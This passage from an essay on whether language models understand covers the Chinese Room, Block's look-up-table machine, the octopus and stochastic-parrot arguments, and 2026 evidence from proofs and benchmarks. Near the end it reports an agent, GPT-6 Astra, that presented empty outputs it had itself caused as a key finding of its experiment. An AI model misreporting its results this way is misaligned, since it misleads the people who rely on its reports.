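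Others proposed the *robot reply*, in which the program controls a robot with a television camera and limbs, so that its symbols are connected with things it sees and handles. Searle observes that this already concedes that shuffling symbols is not enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he does not know this and sees only more symbols. The argument again depends on what the man inside knows, so it will not persuade anyone who accepts the systems reply.

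Searle also briefly answers Turing's argument about other people, which is one of the replies he considers. He says the question is what he is attributing to other people when he says they understand, not how he knows that they do. He argues that it can't be computation and its output, since those can exist without understanding.

Searle did treat behaviour, including conversation, as evidence of understanding, but evidence that knowledge of the mechanism could override. If someone built a robot whose behaviour was indistinguishable from a person's, he thought it would be rational, even irresistible, to credit it with understanding, as long as we knew nothing more about it. If we then learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did, he thought we would withdraw that credit.

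Searle would accept that a machine understands if it had causal powers equal to the brain's. He thought people were machines of this kind, and that Martians with quite different chemistry might be too, just as something other than chlorophyll might carry out photosynthesis. But he did not say which powers matter or how to detect them. By his standard, neither a conversation nor a description of a program could show whether a machine understands.

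### From a rulebook to a trained network

Searle wrote in 1980 about programs that people had written line by line. A language model is also a program, and a person with a pencil could in principle run it by turning the incoming words into numbers, multiplying and adding them according to the model's parameters, and turning the result back into a word. GPT-3 uses each of its 175 billion parameters about once for every token. At one multiplication a second, without sleep, the person would need about 5,500 years to produce a single token. This doesn't refute Searle, who needs only a possible case and claimed that his point held for any formal program. If his argument works against Schank's program, it also works against a language model. But our confidence about what would be going on in the room comes from picturing a man with a rulebook, which is very different from the real process.

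A trained network also makes it harder to say whose understanding the answers reflect. Searle held that any meaning in a computer's symbols is in the minds of the people who program it and use it. This described Schank's program well, because someone who knew about restaurants had written its script. GPT-3's developers wrote no such script. They adjusted its parameters to fit text by millions of writers, and it answers questions that none of those writers considered. Its answers could still be said to reflect the writers' understanding, but much less directly than the answers of Schank's program reflected its programmers' understanding.

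Searle came closest to discussing such a system in his answer to the *brain simulator reply*, which supposes a program that imitates the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain as she reads a story and answers questions about it. Searle replaces the neurons with water pipes, whose connections stand for synapses. A man looks up which valves to open and close, and Chinese answers come out at the end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the simulation copies the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to produce understanding. A language model resembles a brain far less than the pipes do, so by his reasoning it is a worse candidate for understanding. Many readers find this case less convincing than the original room, because a Chinese speaker understands Chinese even though none of her neurons does.

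The third difference concerns Searle's rule that we should stop crediting a system with understanding once we can explain its behaviour without doing so. Schank's programmers could point to the part of the script that led to "no". Anyone with a language model's parameters can list every multiplication behind an answer, but that explains the answer only as well as a list of neuron firings would explain a person's remark. We can't tell from either list whether the system has worked out what happened in the restaurant. To find that out, researchers have to look for more general patterns inside the model.

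Šekrst (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, applies the Chinese Room to language models and reaches a sceptical view. She argues that a student who learns from a mistake grasps the principle behind it, whereas a model that corrects itself only adjusts to statistical patterns. She adds that researchers still do not clearly understand why models produce particular false statements. She notes that people's minds are also opaque, but that introspection and behaviour support the belief that people understand.

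Her two claims about models are hard to reconcile. If nobody can yet explain why a model produces a given answer, it is too early to be sure that the answer comes only from correlation. "Statistical" describes what training rewards, which is good prediction, and a model might predict well in more than one way.

### The look-up-table machine

Searle's argument applies to every program, which is why so many people resist it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block uses a single example, a machine that converses perfectly but is so simple that hardly anyone would call it intelligent.

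Block begins with the fact that people can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite, though enormous. He imagines a large team writing down every such conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the team answers as a particular person would, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha. The machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine picks at random a conversation that begins with A and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and prints the next sentence. It can go on like this until the hour is up.

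A more compact version stores a tree in which each thing the judge might type leads to one reply, and each reply branches into everything the judge might type next.

Block draws a conclusion about what intelligence is:

1. The machine can reply sensibly to anything a judge types within the time limit.
2. The machine is not intelligent, because it only finds and prints replies that other people thought of.
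3. So the ability to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and it matters how a machine produces its replies.

Block said that his machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", but in an online comment signed NedBlock (2010) he changed the toaster to a juke-box. A juke-box is the better comparison because it plays what someone has recorded. Turing's recorded sonnet, with a switch to play it, works the same way on a smaller scale, but Block's machine also has a recorded reply to every follow-up question.

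One objection to Block's argument is that it would count against all machines, because any machine's intelligence belongs to its designers. Block replies that if designers gave a machine ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is even though our parents had much to do with it. But if the look-up-table machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of that pun.

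A second worry is that Block is prejudiced in favour of minds like ours. He answers by imagining Martians who talk, trade and make films as we do but process information quite differently. He would call them intelligent without hesitation. He claims only that one particular way of producing replies does not count as intelligent, so many other ways still could.

He also denies that he is changing the meaning of "intelligence". Suppose that Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, and we think him a genius. Then we learn that he has been playing each grandmaster's moves against the other, a trick he found in a comic book. We stop thinking him a genius, though his moves are the same. The ordinary idea of intelligence therefore already depends on how good performance is produced.

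According to Block, the machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps the use of general principles for learning and solving problems. He admitted that he could not say much more. Evidence of intelligence would therefore have to include something about how the machine works. Block's argument rules out far less than Searle's, but its premise is easier to accept. Almost everyone grants it, since few people would argue that a juke-box has a mind.

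### How large the table would have to be

Block himself raised the objection that his machine would have to store too many conversations. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. Block supposed, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's test uses about 100 sentences. There would then be (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

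One message is enough to make the point. At one bit per letter, which is within Shannon's range for English, each further letter doubles the number of sensible texts. A message of 300 letters, the longest that Jones and Bergen allowed in their test, therefore has about

2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰

sensible versions. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a table with one reply for each version would need some 20 billion entries per atom. Shannon's lowest figure, 0.6 bits, gives about 10⁵⁴ versions, which is still more than the number of atoms in the Earth, and the total reaches 10⁹⁰ again at about 500 letters. Only the judge's letters count, because the tree needs just one reply to each thing the judge might type. And a bigger table hardly helps. One a thousand times the size would last for only ten more letters.

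Stuart Shieber, the referee who had reported on the first Loebner contest, turned this into a defence of the test in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). He asked how long a memorising machine could keep up a conversation if it used the whole universe as its memory. He assumed one bit in every cube with sides of 10⁻³⁵ metres, the scale below which storing information would make the region collapse into a black hole, and rounded up generously to 10²⁰⁰ bits. Since 2⁶⁷⁰ is a little more than 10²⁰⁰, the machine would run out of memory after about 670 letters, or less than a minute of speech. Even if his estimate were too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, about 4,000 letters would be enough to expose the machine, which is under five minutes of conversation.

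A memory the size of the universe would also be useless, because fetching a reply would take billions of years. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, therefore required that a signal be able to reach the edge of the memory and return before the test ends. This limits the machine's radius to about 13 light-seconds, or four million kilometres, and the longest test it can pass to 27 seconds. If the capacity of a region depends on its surface rather than its volume, as work in quantum gravity suggests, the limit falls to 18 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile that stored a trillion bits in every cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds.

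One gap remains in the argument, because a judge sees only a few conversations, which a machine could easily have stored. The table has to be impossibly large only if the machine can also handle the conversations the judge did not try. Shieber closes the gap with the *interactive proof*, an idea from computer science in which someone asks a prover random questions and becomes convinced of a claim with a small, calculable chance of error.

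He explains the principle with a dartboard that has a red region of unknown size. If you throw darts at random and 75% land in the red, the red region is probably more than half of the board, and every further throw makes it more certain. In the same way, suppose that a machine replies sensibly in at least 75% of *k* conversations that someone has picked at random. If it could really handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the chance of so good a score would be less than

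e^(−k/16),

which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A machine that can handle half of all conversations of a minute or more cannot have them in storage, because half of 2⁶⁷⁰ is still 2⁶⁶⁹. It must be producing its replies in some other way.

Real judges do not pick conversations at random. Most of the games in San Diego included small talk, and a table of common openings would be much smaller. Block also thought that, because people in a long test misread sentences, get bored and complain, a machine might do as well as most of them with a modest number of stored conversations and some tricks like ELIZA's. Weintraub's program and Eugene Goostman were close to this kind of machine. Shieber's result therefore protects the test only when judges ask things that nobody would expect, though a single strange sentence is usually enough.

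The same arithmetic applies to language models. GPT-3's parameters take up about 2.8 × 10¹² bits, or roughly 2⁴¹. A table of that size, with only one bit for each reply, could cover every sensible message up to about 41 letters long. The question "What did you have for breakfast on your birthday last year?" is longer than that. A model may well have memorised particular passages, but it cannot store a reply to every question of ordinary length, so it has to construct replies from something far smaller than a list of them.

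### Whether the size matters

In his 2010 comment, Block agreed that the machine was impossible but said it did not matter, because "the point is a conceptual one". He was arguing against a definition of intelligence, and a definition has to hold even in worlds unlike ours, as Copeland noted about Shannon and McCarthy's dictionary. Maudlin took the same position in 2026. He wrote that the table would be larger than the visible universe, but that this was beside the point. Once we know that an unintelligent system can produce the right behaviour, it is an open question how large or complicated such a system has to be. He added that language models now settle the question, because they are unintelligent systems with generally good output and are much smaller than the universe.

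Shieber grants that Block's machine is conceivable and that passing the test therefore does not logically guarantee intelligence. He claims that, in a world with our physics, passing is excellent evidence that a machine is not a memoriser. He also says that he has answered only Block's objection and that another might succeed.

The two sides mostly answer different questions. Block and Maudlin are right that passing the test is not the same thing as being intelligent, and no calculation about storage can change that. Shieber is right that a real machine that passes could not be a look-up table, so nobody who wants to know about an actual machine should worry about that possibility. Maudlin tries to connect the two questions in his remark about language models, but he assumes that the models are unintelligent, which the people he was answering dispute. He would need separate evidence about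 how the models work.

Shieber describes the deeper disagreement with two everyday comparisons. Some people think intelligence is like a bad cold, with symptoms and a hidden cause. A boy can fake the symptoms to stay home from school without having the germ. Others think it is like fluency in Italian. If someone has talked with you for an hour in perfect Italian, it makes no sense to say he is only faking fluency, because there is nothing more to fluency than talking like that. Block's machine shows that intelligence cannot be *entirely* like fluency. But it is only one example of symptoms without the germ, and it could never exist.

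A 2014 paper on Block's machine, *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test*, would restrict the example further by requiring that the table be exhaustive, rather than rely on some vaguely imagined set of tricks, and that thinking beings not create it by acting out responses to every possible input. Block's machine deliberately breaks the second requirement, and his 2010 comment stresses that the whole idea is to have live, intelligent people supply the replies in advance. This weakens the example as a case of conversation without intelligence, because someone who understood the question worked out every good reply in the table beforehand.

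### The octopus and the parrot

Critics of language models have concentrated on what the models learn from, because the models do not store whole conversations and nobody writes their rules by hand. The central idea is *grounding*, the connection between words and the things they are about. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues trace it from Searle to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In 1990 Harnad compared a system that defines its symbols only through other symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more Chinese words. He argued that at some point a symbol has to connect with something outside language, such as a perception.

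In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller proposed a thought experiment about language models. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages and eventually takes the place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well, but when the other islander asks for help defending against a bear, it fails because it has never had any contact with the world that the words refer to.

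Their reasoning has these steps:

1. To understand language, one has to connect words with something outside language.
2. Text contains only words.
3. So a system that learns from text alone cannot learn to understand, however large it becomes.

The story also contains a prediction that a system of this kind will give itself away when something unfamiliar happens. French expected the same in 1990, but the prediction has not held up well. An octopus that has overheard two islanders chatting knows nothing about bears, but language models have learned from a great deal of text about bears, sticks and running away, and current models can give sensible advice about bear attacks. An emergency that nobody has written about would be a fairer test, though even then a model can combine what people have written about similar things, much as models could judge invented words.

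The argument can survive a failed prediction. Suppose the octopus had read everything ever written about bears and could talk the islander through the attack. Someone who believes understanding requires contact with the world would still say it didn't know what a bear was. No conversation could be evidence against that view. On Harnad's account, the evidence for understanding would be a connection between the machine's symbols and what it perceives or does.

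In 2021 Bender and several co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that join pieces of language according to probability, with no reference to meaning. For Jefferson and Turing, a parrot was a speaker that only repeats what someone has taught it. A language model can't be a parrot in this older sense because it could not store enough sentences to repeat, as the arithmetic of the look-up table shows.

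The word "stochastic" is accurate, since a model chooses its words by probability. But in the example of the councilmen and the demonstrators, the probabilities reflected facts about councils and protests. The two sides disagree about whether picking up such facts from text amounts to learning what the words mean, and the phrase "with no reference to meaning" assumes that it does not.

### Meaning from relations and from other speakers

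In 2022, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill rejected the claim that meaning requires contact with things. They defended a *conceptual role* account, on which a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Nobody has seen justice, a prime number or a quark. People learn what these words mean from how they connect with other words. A prime number, for example, is a whole number greater than one that is divisible only by one and itself. Text contains these connections, so a system that learns from text can acquire much of the meaning of such words, and perhaps of others.

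This account is convincing for "prime number" but less so for "left". A learner with only text could find out that left is the opposite of right, that the heart is slightly to the left, and that someone facing north has west on the left. Without a body or a picture, it still could not tell which side that is. Harnad's dictionary has the same problem with every word if none of its words connects with anything outside it. Piantadosi and Hill can reply that a learner with the whole network of relations may need only a few such connections to fix the meanings of all the other words. On their view, we should look for evidence that a model's concepts stand in the right relations to each other. Careful questioning can provide some of this evidence, and so can study of the model's internals.

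In 2024 Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued that language models may inherit reference from the community whose writing they learn from, as people do when they use names. We can talk about the mathematician Peano or the Andromeda galaxy without any contact with them, because we belong to a community in which those words have a history of use. A student who hears "Peano" in a lecture and repeats it is talking about Peano, even if everything else the student believes about him is false.

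If they are right, the octopus could refer to bears after all, because the islanders' words were already about bears. But exposure to a word can't be enough, since a real parrot that picks up "Peano" from a lecturer is not talking about the mathematician. The student presumably differs from the parrot in intending to use the name as the lecturer did, and whether a language model can intend anything is about as hard to decide as whether it understands. Reference also requires much less than understanding, because the student might know nothing about Peano except the name. Under this argument, the evidence that a model's words refer would come mostly from what text it learned from and how, and a fluent conversation would add little.

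Ellie Pavlick argued in 2023 that thought experiments cannot settle the question. Grounding is supposed to give a mind's concepts a certain structure, and researchers can examine whether a language model's internal representations have it. This would make the disagreement partly empirical, but Searle would not accept the result, because in his view a structure that a program produces is only more form.

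### Machines that see and act

The premise that models learn only from text is also out of date. Many current models take in images and sound, and some work as *agents*, which act, observe the result and adjust. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes a file and then cannot open it. The agent's use of the words "file" and "delete" has now had a result it can observe, which is the kind of link between perception and action that critics had asked for. Van Duijn and colleagues think this weakens the octopus thought experiment.

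They also list reasons for caution. The response usually reaches the model as more text, and it changes the model's parameters only if developers use the episode for further training. A mistake also cannot physically hurt or kill the agent. Searle's answer to the robot reply applies here too, since the man in the room would see a report that the file is missing as just another string of symbols. Harnad's followers would see an agent with a camera as a step towards understanding, but Searle would not. To their knowledge, nobody has yet tested whether acting in the world changes how a model represents what its words are about.

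Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that neither "stochastic parrot" nor "full understander" fits the evidence, and that the dispute is partly about words. They also repeat a 2026 warning from the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf against *anthropocentric bias*, the habit of dismissing an ability because a machine achieves it in an unfamiliar way, or of holding machines to standards that people would not meet.

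That warning is compatible with Maudlin's claim that likeness to human thinking is relevant evidence. If we found that a machine worked out its answers much as we do, we would have a strong reason to say that it understood them. Learning that it worked differently would remove that reason but would not give us a reason to deny that it understood, because Block's Martians work differently too. To argue that it didn't understand, we would need more specific evidence, such as its apparent knowledge of a subject breaking down when a question is reworded.

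## What problem-solving and errors show about understanding

A machine that understands what it says should be able to use what it knows to solve problems it hasn't been given the answers to, and its grasp of a subject shouldn't depend on how a question is worded. In February 2026, four researchers at UC San Diego argued in *Nature* that language models had already done enough to count as generally intelligent.

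### Inferring intelligence from what a system does

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, start from the way people judge each other. Nobody looks inside a colleague's head to check that the colleague understands. We infer it from conversation and problem-solving, because intelligence explains what the colleague does better than anything else we can think of. Chen and colleagues want to apply the same inference to machines. (Leon Bergen, a linguist on the team, is not the Benjamin Bergen who ran Turing tests with Jones.)

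Chen and colleagues hold that no single test is decisive and that evidence accumulates, so they sort it into three tiers. The lowest includes basic literacy and passing a Turing test, as GPT-4.5 did when judges chose it as the human in 73% of its games. The expert tier includes gold medals at mathematical olympiads, solutions to PhD exam problems and scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. They think current models have reached the first two tiers, and that the third can't be a requirement because hardly any human would meet it.

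People who call language models stochastic parrots expect them to fail on truly new problems. Chen and colleagues reply that sceptics who respond to each success by predicting failure just beyond it have stopped testing a hypothesis and show "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". That is a fair criticism of people who made such predictions, but not of Searle, who argued that a program could answer perfectly and still understand nothing.

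Other critics say that models have no picture of the world, only of words. Chen and colleagues answer that language compresses much knowledge about reality, and that models apply this knowledge to other tasks, such as suggesting which experiment to do next. In their view, having a model of the world requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Anyone who can say that a dropped glass would break and a dropped pillow wouldn't has some of that ability. Ali Hasan pointed out in the discussion on Daily Nous that this view conflicts with the Chinese Room, where the man gives correct answers of this kind without understanding them.

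Chen and colleagues don't count the lack of a body against language models either. They say we would credit intelligence to an alien who spoke to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking lost none of his while communicating almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Hawking is a weak example, because he learned about the world with a working body before his illness. Daniel Story, another commenter, pointed out that the article is inconsistent, because it starts from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, then calls it bias to count the tasks that involve movement.

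On agency, they admit that models don't set their own goals. They compare a model with the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a source that gives accurate answers only when asked. Will Conner objected that general intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals in new situations, so the comparison assumes the point in dispute. An oracle that is always right would know a lot, but whether to call it generally intelligent depends on what we want the term for, which the example doesn't settle.

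### What the critics dispute

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and the psychologist Gary Marcus published a short response in *Nature* and a longer version online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they say that Chen and colleagues weakened the meaning of general intelligence. They prefer a 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who described intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They argue that, by that standard, high scores on selected tasks prove little, because developers can train a model on the test itself or on similar material. They use Eugene Goostman to show how easily a program can exploit a test, but that example is out of date now that GPT-4.5 has passed a controlled test.

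They also argue that similar behaviour can come from different processes. In 1964 two psychologists trained pigeons to peck at photographs with people in them, and the pigeons then sorted photographs they had never seen. Nobody concludes from this that pigeons reason about people. The example counts against judging by too few tasks, but not against judging by behaviour in general, because other tasks can reveal what the pigeons lack.

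Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, objects to the method itself. He separates what intelligence is from how we could find out whether something has it, and accuses Chen and colleagues of begging the question. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces their view to functionalism, which explains minds by what they do. On his account, a model that passes the bar exam has behaved as if it knows the law. Chen and colleagues can answer that they treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence, not as its definition. This answer works for most of their article but fails for their reply about world models, where they say that having a world model only takes making the right predictions.

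P. D. Magnus thinks the article's title question is a bad one. In his blog post *Turing cycles*, he calls human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities" and recalls how twentieth-century intelligence testing tempted people to treat it as one thing. He also complains that the article slides from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", a term many people use for something far beyond human ability. He answers the question yes in one sense and no in another. This fits the results of 2026 better than either side's answer, because performance has been very uneven across kinds of work.

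### Proofs

By the time Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote, AI had found correct proofs for some of the many problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They argued that such problems can stay open because few people have tried them, and that the proofs came mostly from searching and recombining known techniques.

The first of those points no longer holds. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. It is one of seven problems that carry a million-dollar prize. In October the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch, in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026), counted solutions or progress on 372 problems and reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New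 Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

More results followed in November. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) describes a research system, running on an unreleased Anthropic model, that proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing in less than about three days. Physicists OpenAI had appointed then affirmed the computer-checked version of an AI proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the nuclear forces. The written version is 1,147 pages long (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*).

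These proofs are a different kind of evidence from conversation because a program checks that each step follows logically, whereas a judge can mistake a typing error for a sign of humanity. The models could not have memorised the proofs, since no one had found them before. A sceptic can still say that the models searched until something worked, as Deep Blue did in chess.

A model that finds proofs must be good at telling which steps are promising, because blind search would take far too long. If a proof takes 60 steps, with ten permissible moves at each step, there are 10⁶⁰ possible sequences, and a computer that checked a trillion a second would need about 3 × 10⁴⁰ years to get through them. Real proofs are longer and offer more choices. Much of what mathematicians call understanding a field is this ability to recognize promising steps. Recombining known techniques doesn't rule out understanding,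 because human mathematicians do the same.

Language models can write proofs, but this is weaker evidence of other abilities than it would be in a person. Proofs, like conversation, are now close to what developers train the models to produce, because a program can check a proof.

### Fifty calculations in physics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests how far agents get with ordinary research problems, using 50 unpublished calculations collected from experts in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and specialists in a neighbouring field much longer. Many are versions of published work in which the contributor changed some feature so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one.

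In one problem, the solver has to find the "Page time", a moment in the evaporation of a black hole, for a black hole in a four-dimensional spacetime. The published paper used five dimensions, so the solver must find it, adapt its equations, notice that they are ill-behaved at the end points and write a program to solve them numerically. One of the paper's authors took about a day.

Chandra and colleagues ran each agent once with access to the web and once without, and graded only the final answers.

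| Agent | Correct with web access | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

Astra answered 49 of 50 problems correctly, so its true success rate on problems like these is probably between 89% and nearly 100%. The problem it missed, which no agent solved, asked for an equation that would produce a given curve and involved some wordplay. Chandra and colleagues first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but when they consulted the contributors, they found subtle errors in the human solutions.

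The small difference between the two columns suggests that models have memorised much of the physics literature, including formulas that a person would have to look up. Memorisation explains only part of the performance, because the agent still has to recognise which formula applies and what to change, as would a physicist who knew the literature by heart.

The problems are a limited measure of a physicist's ability. Contributors held back anything important enough to publish, and some had used AI to work out their solutions, so an answer may have leaked. Calculation also comes late in research, after someone has built a theory and asked a good question about it. Chandra and colleagues say that, in their experience, agents rarely switch to a related, easier problem when the first proves too hard, and the problems agents propose dwell on details a human might find dull. They didn't measure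 either tendency.

### Work without an answer key

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six models 11 realistic tasks based on its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the standards they apply to colleagues. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would hand over a task only to a model that met all the requirements, and it would have rejected or sent back all of these results.

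Epoch repeated the comparison with newer models in November. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that again none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score nearly the same on Epoch's benchmark index. In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and prefer their own output to better work by people.

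A score of zero tasks makes the models look weaker than they are. Epoch had removed a basic charting task from the October set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. The models were also held to the standard of an Epoch employee, and many intelligent people who had never worked there would fail some of the tasks. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre.

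In October, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered graph, which might be surprising from a model that can adapt a black-hole calculation in minutes. Hong and colleagues noticed that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, and worse where they had to pick up a pattern from examples or exercise judgement. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls this uneven ability "Jagged AGI" and writes that the gaps are harder to describe now that they no longer consist of simple errors or invented facts.

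Training may partly explain why models do better on physics problems than on office work. Physics problems with a single numerical answer resemble the checkable problems that developers train on, but nobody can write a program to check whether a research question is interesting. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from this difference in training and how much from a lack of understanding, because both would lead to poor judgement on open-ended work.

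### Changing the wording

Researchers can test for understanding more directly by altering a problem in a way that shouldn't make it harder. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school arithmetic problems from a well-known benchmark into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Scores fell when only the numbers changed, which suggests that the models had partly memorized the original questions.

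The team then added a sentence that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Some models subtracted the five and answered 185. Adding such sentences lowered the models' accuracy by as much as 65%.

Developers have since replaced the models behind these results, and the best current ones do much better. The physics problems are in effect a harder version of the same test, because the contributors changed published calculations, and Chandra and colleagues added values for irrelevant quantities as well as relevant ones. GPT-6 Astra still got 49 right. Weaker models of the same year failed in the old way. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3 both looked up the paper on the five-dimensional black hole and used its formulas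 unchanged in four dimensions. Even Claude Opus 5.5 once took its starting data from a published paper when the question specified something different, though it avoided the mistake when it had no web access.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a 2025 study of medical tests by Gu and colleagues, which found that models often stayed accurate when key information was missing but became unstable after minor changes. A model that answers correctly without the evidence a question depends on must be using something else, such as the way examiners phrase their options, so its score measures familiarity with exams. This finding is more serious than a drop in accuracy because it casts doubt on the correct answers too.

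### Definitions without use

Teachers often check understanding by asking for a definition. Mancoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why this usually works. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions, which they call *keystones*, can rule them all out. If a machine can misunderstand in ways that no person would, it may answer the keystones correctly without having the concept. They call this false appearance of understanding a *potemkin*, after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

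"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Each model had to define a concept, then decide whether an example fitted it, produce an example and edit one. In one case GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The *potemkin rate* is the share of later questions about a correctly defined concept that a model gets wrong. It averaged 40% for producing examples and 40% for editing them. For yes-or-no questions about examples, the team scaled the rate so that guessing scores 100%. The average was 55%, so the models got a little over a quarter of those questions wrong.

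So a correct definition from one of these models was poor evidence that it could use the concept. Correct definitions, like conversation, may not be as good evidence of understanding in a machine as they are in a person.

The team also tried a stricter measure, under which a model understands a concept only if it correctly answers ten further questions about its use. Someone who gets each question right 95% of the time will answer all ten correctly only about 60% of the time, so a competent person would often be judged not to understand a concept. A model that is right 72% of the time would answer all ten correctly about once in 27 attempts. The measure does separate the two, but interpreting a model's score requires human scores on the same questions.

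Developers have replaced all seven models, and no comparable figures show how the models of late 2026 would do. The physics results suggest that the strongest models now apply technical concepts reliably, but Epoch's tests contain at least one lapse that looks like a potemkin. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Since it can build such experiments, it can presumably explain what an output limit does, but it didn't apply that knowledge to its own results.

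### Which errors count

Chen and colleagues say that errors don't disqualify a machine, because people have false memories and biases and often state them with confidence. This shows that a system can understand and still make mistakes, but not that a model's mistakes are of the same kind as ours. Elisa Freschi argued in the Daily Nous discussion that they aren't, because a model goes wrong by choosing the wrong statistical associate.

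But people also make mistakes that seem bizarre if you expect understanding to be consistent. In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Wason showed people four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides might be, for example, A, K, 4 and 7. He asked which cards they had to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7. About one person in ten got it right, though nearly all of them could have said what the rule meant. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students a problem with the same logic about under-age drinking, and about three in four solved it.

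Irrelevant details mislead people as well. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told 97 schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, and 76 of them worked out an age from the numbers. We conclude that the children were treating the question as a school exercise rather than a description of a ship, not that they couldn't add. The models that subtracted the small kiwis may have done something similar, since school problems rarely include a number that isn't needed.

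Sensitivity to wording is therefore compatible with some understanding. A single wrong answer is weak evidence against understanding, and even a strange one may not be strong evidence. It matters more whether the system recognises the error when it has the means to. The physicists whose solutions contained errors recognised them as soon as Chandra and colleagues raised the discrepancy, so nobody doubts that they understand their own calculations. If a model supplies a word that doesn't rhyme but would identify the mistake if asked, its error is closer to a slip, although people who know what a rhyme is don't make that slip two times in five.

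Knowing where one is likely to be wrong also matters. Another commenter on Daily Nous observed that a philosophy professor could say in advance which of their answers were shaky, and that we could check this against their actual mistakes. Some evidence suggests that models do this badly. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The two often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while models still classified the source confidently. Comparing only the verdicts would have missed this difference. The study used models from 2025 or earlier, and developers can train models' confidence, so the result may not hold for current ones.

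Astra's misreading of its own experiment is harder to excuse than the mistakes with the kiwis or the cards, because the agent had set the limit itself and could see which runs came back empty. If a new researcher had done this, a supervisor would conclude that the researcher hadn't yet grasped what the experiment was measuring, but wouldn't doubt that they could do physics. The same conclusion seems right for Astra, though it leaves open how well the model understands other subjects.

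## Evidence from inside the models

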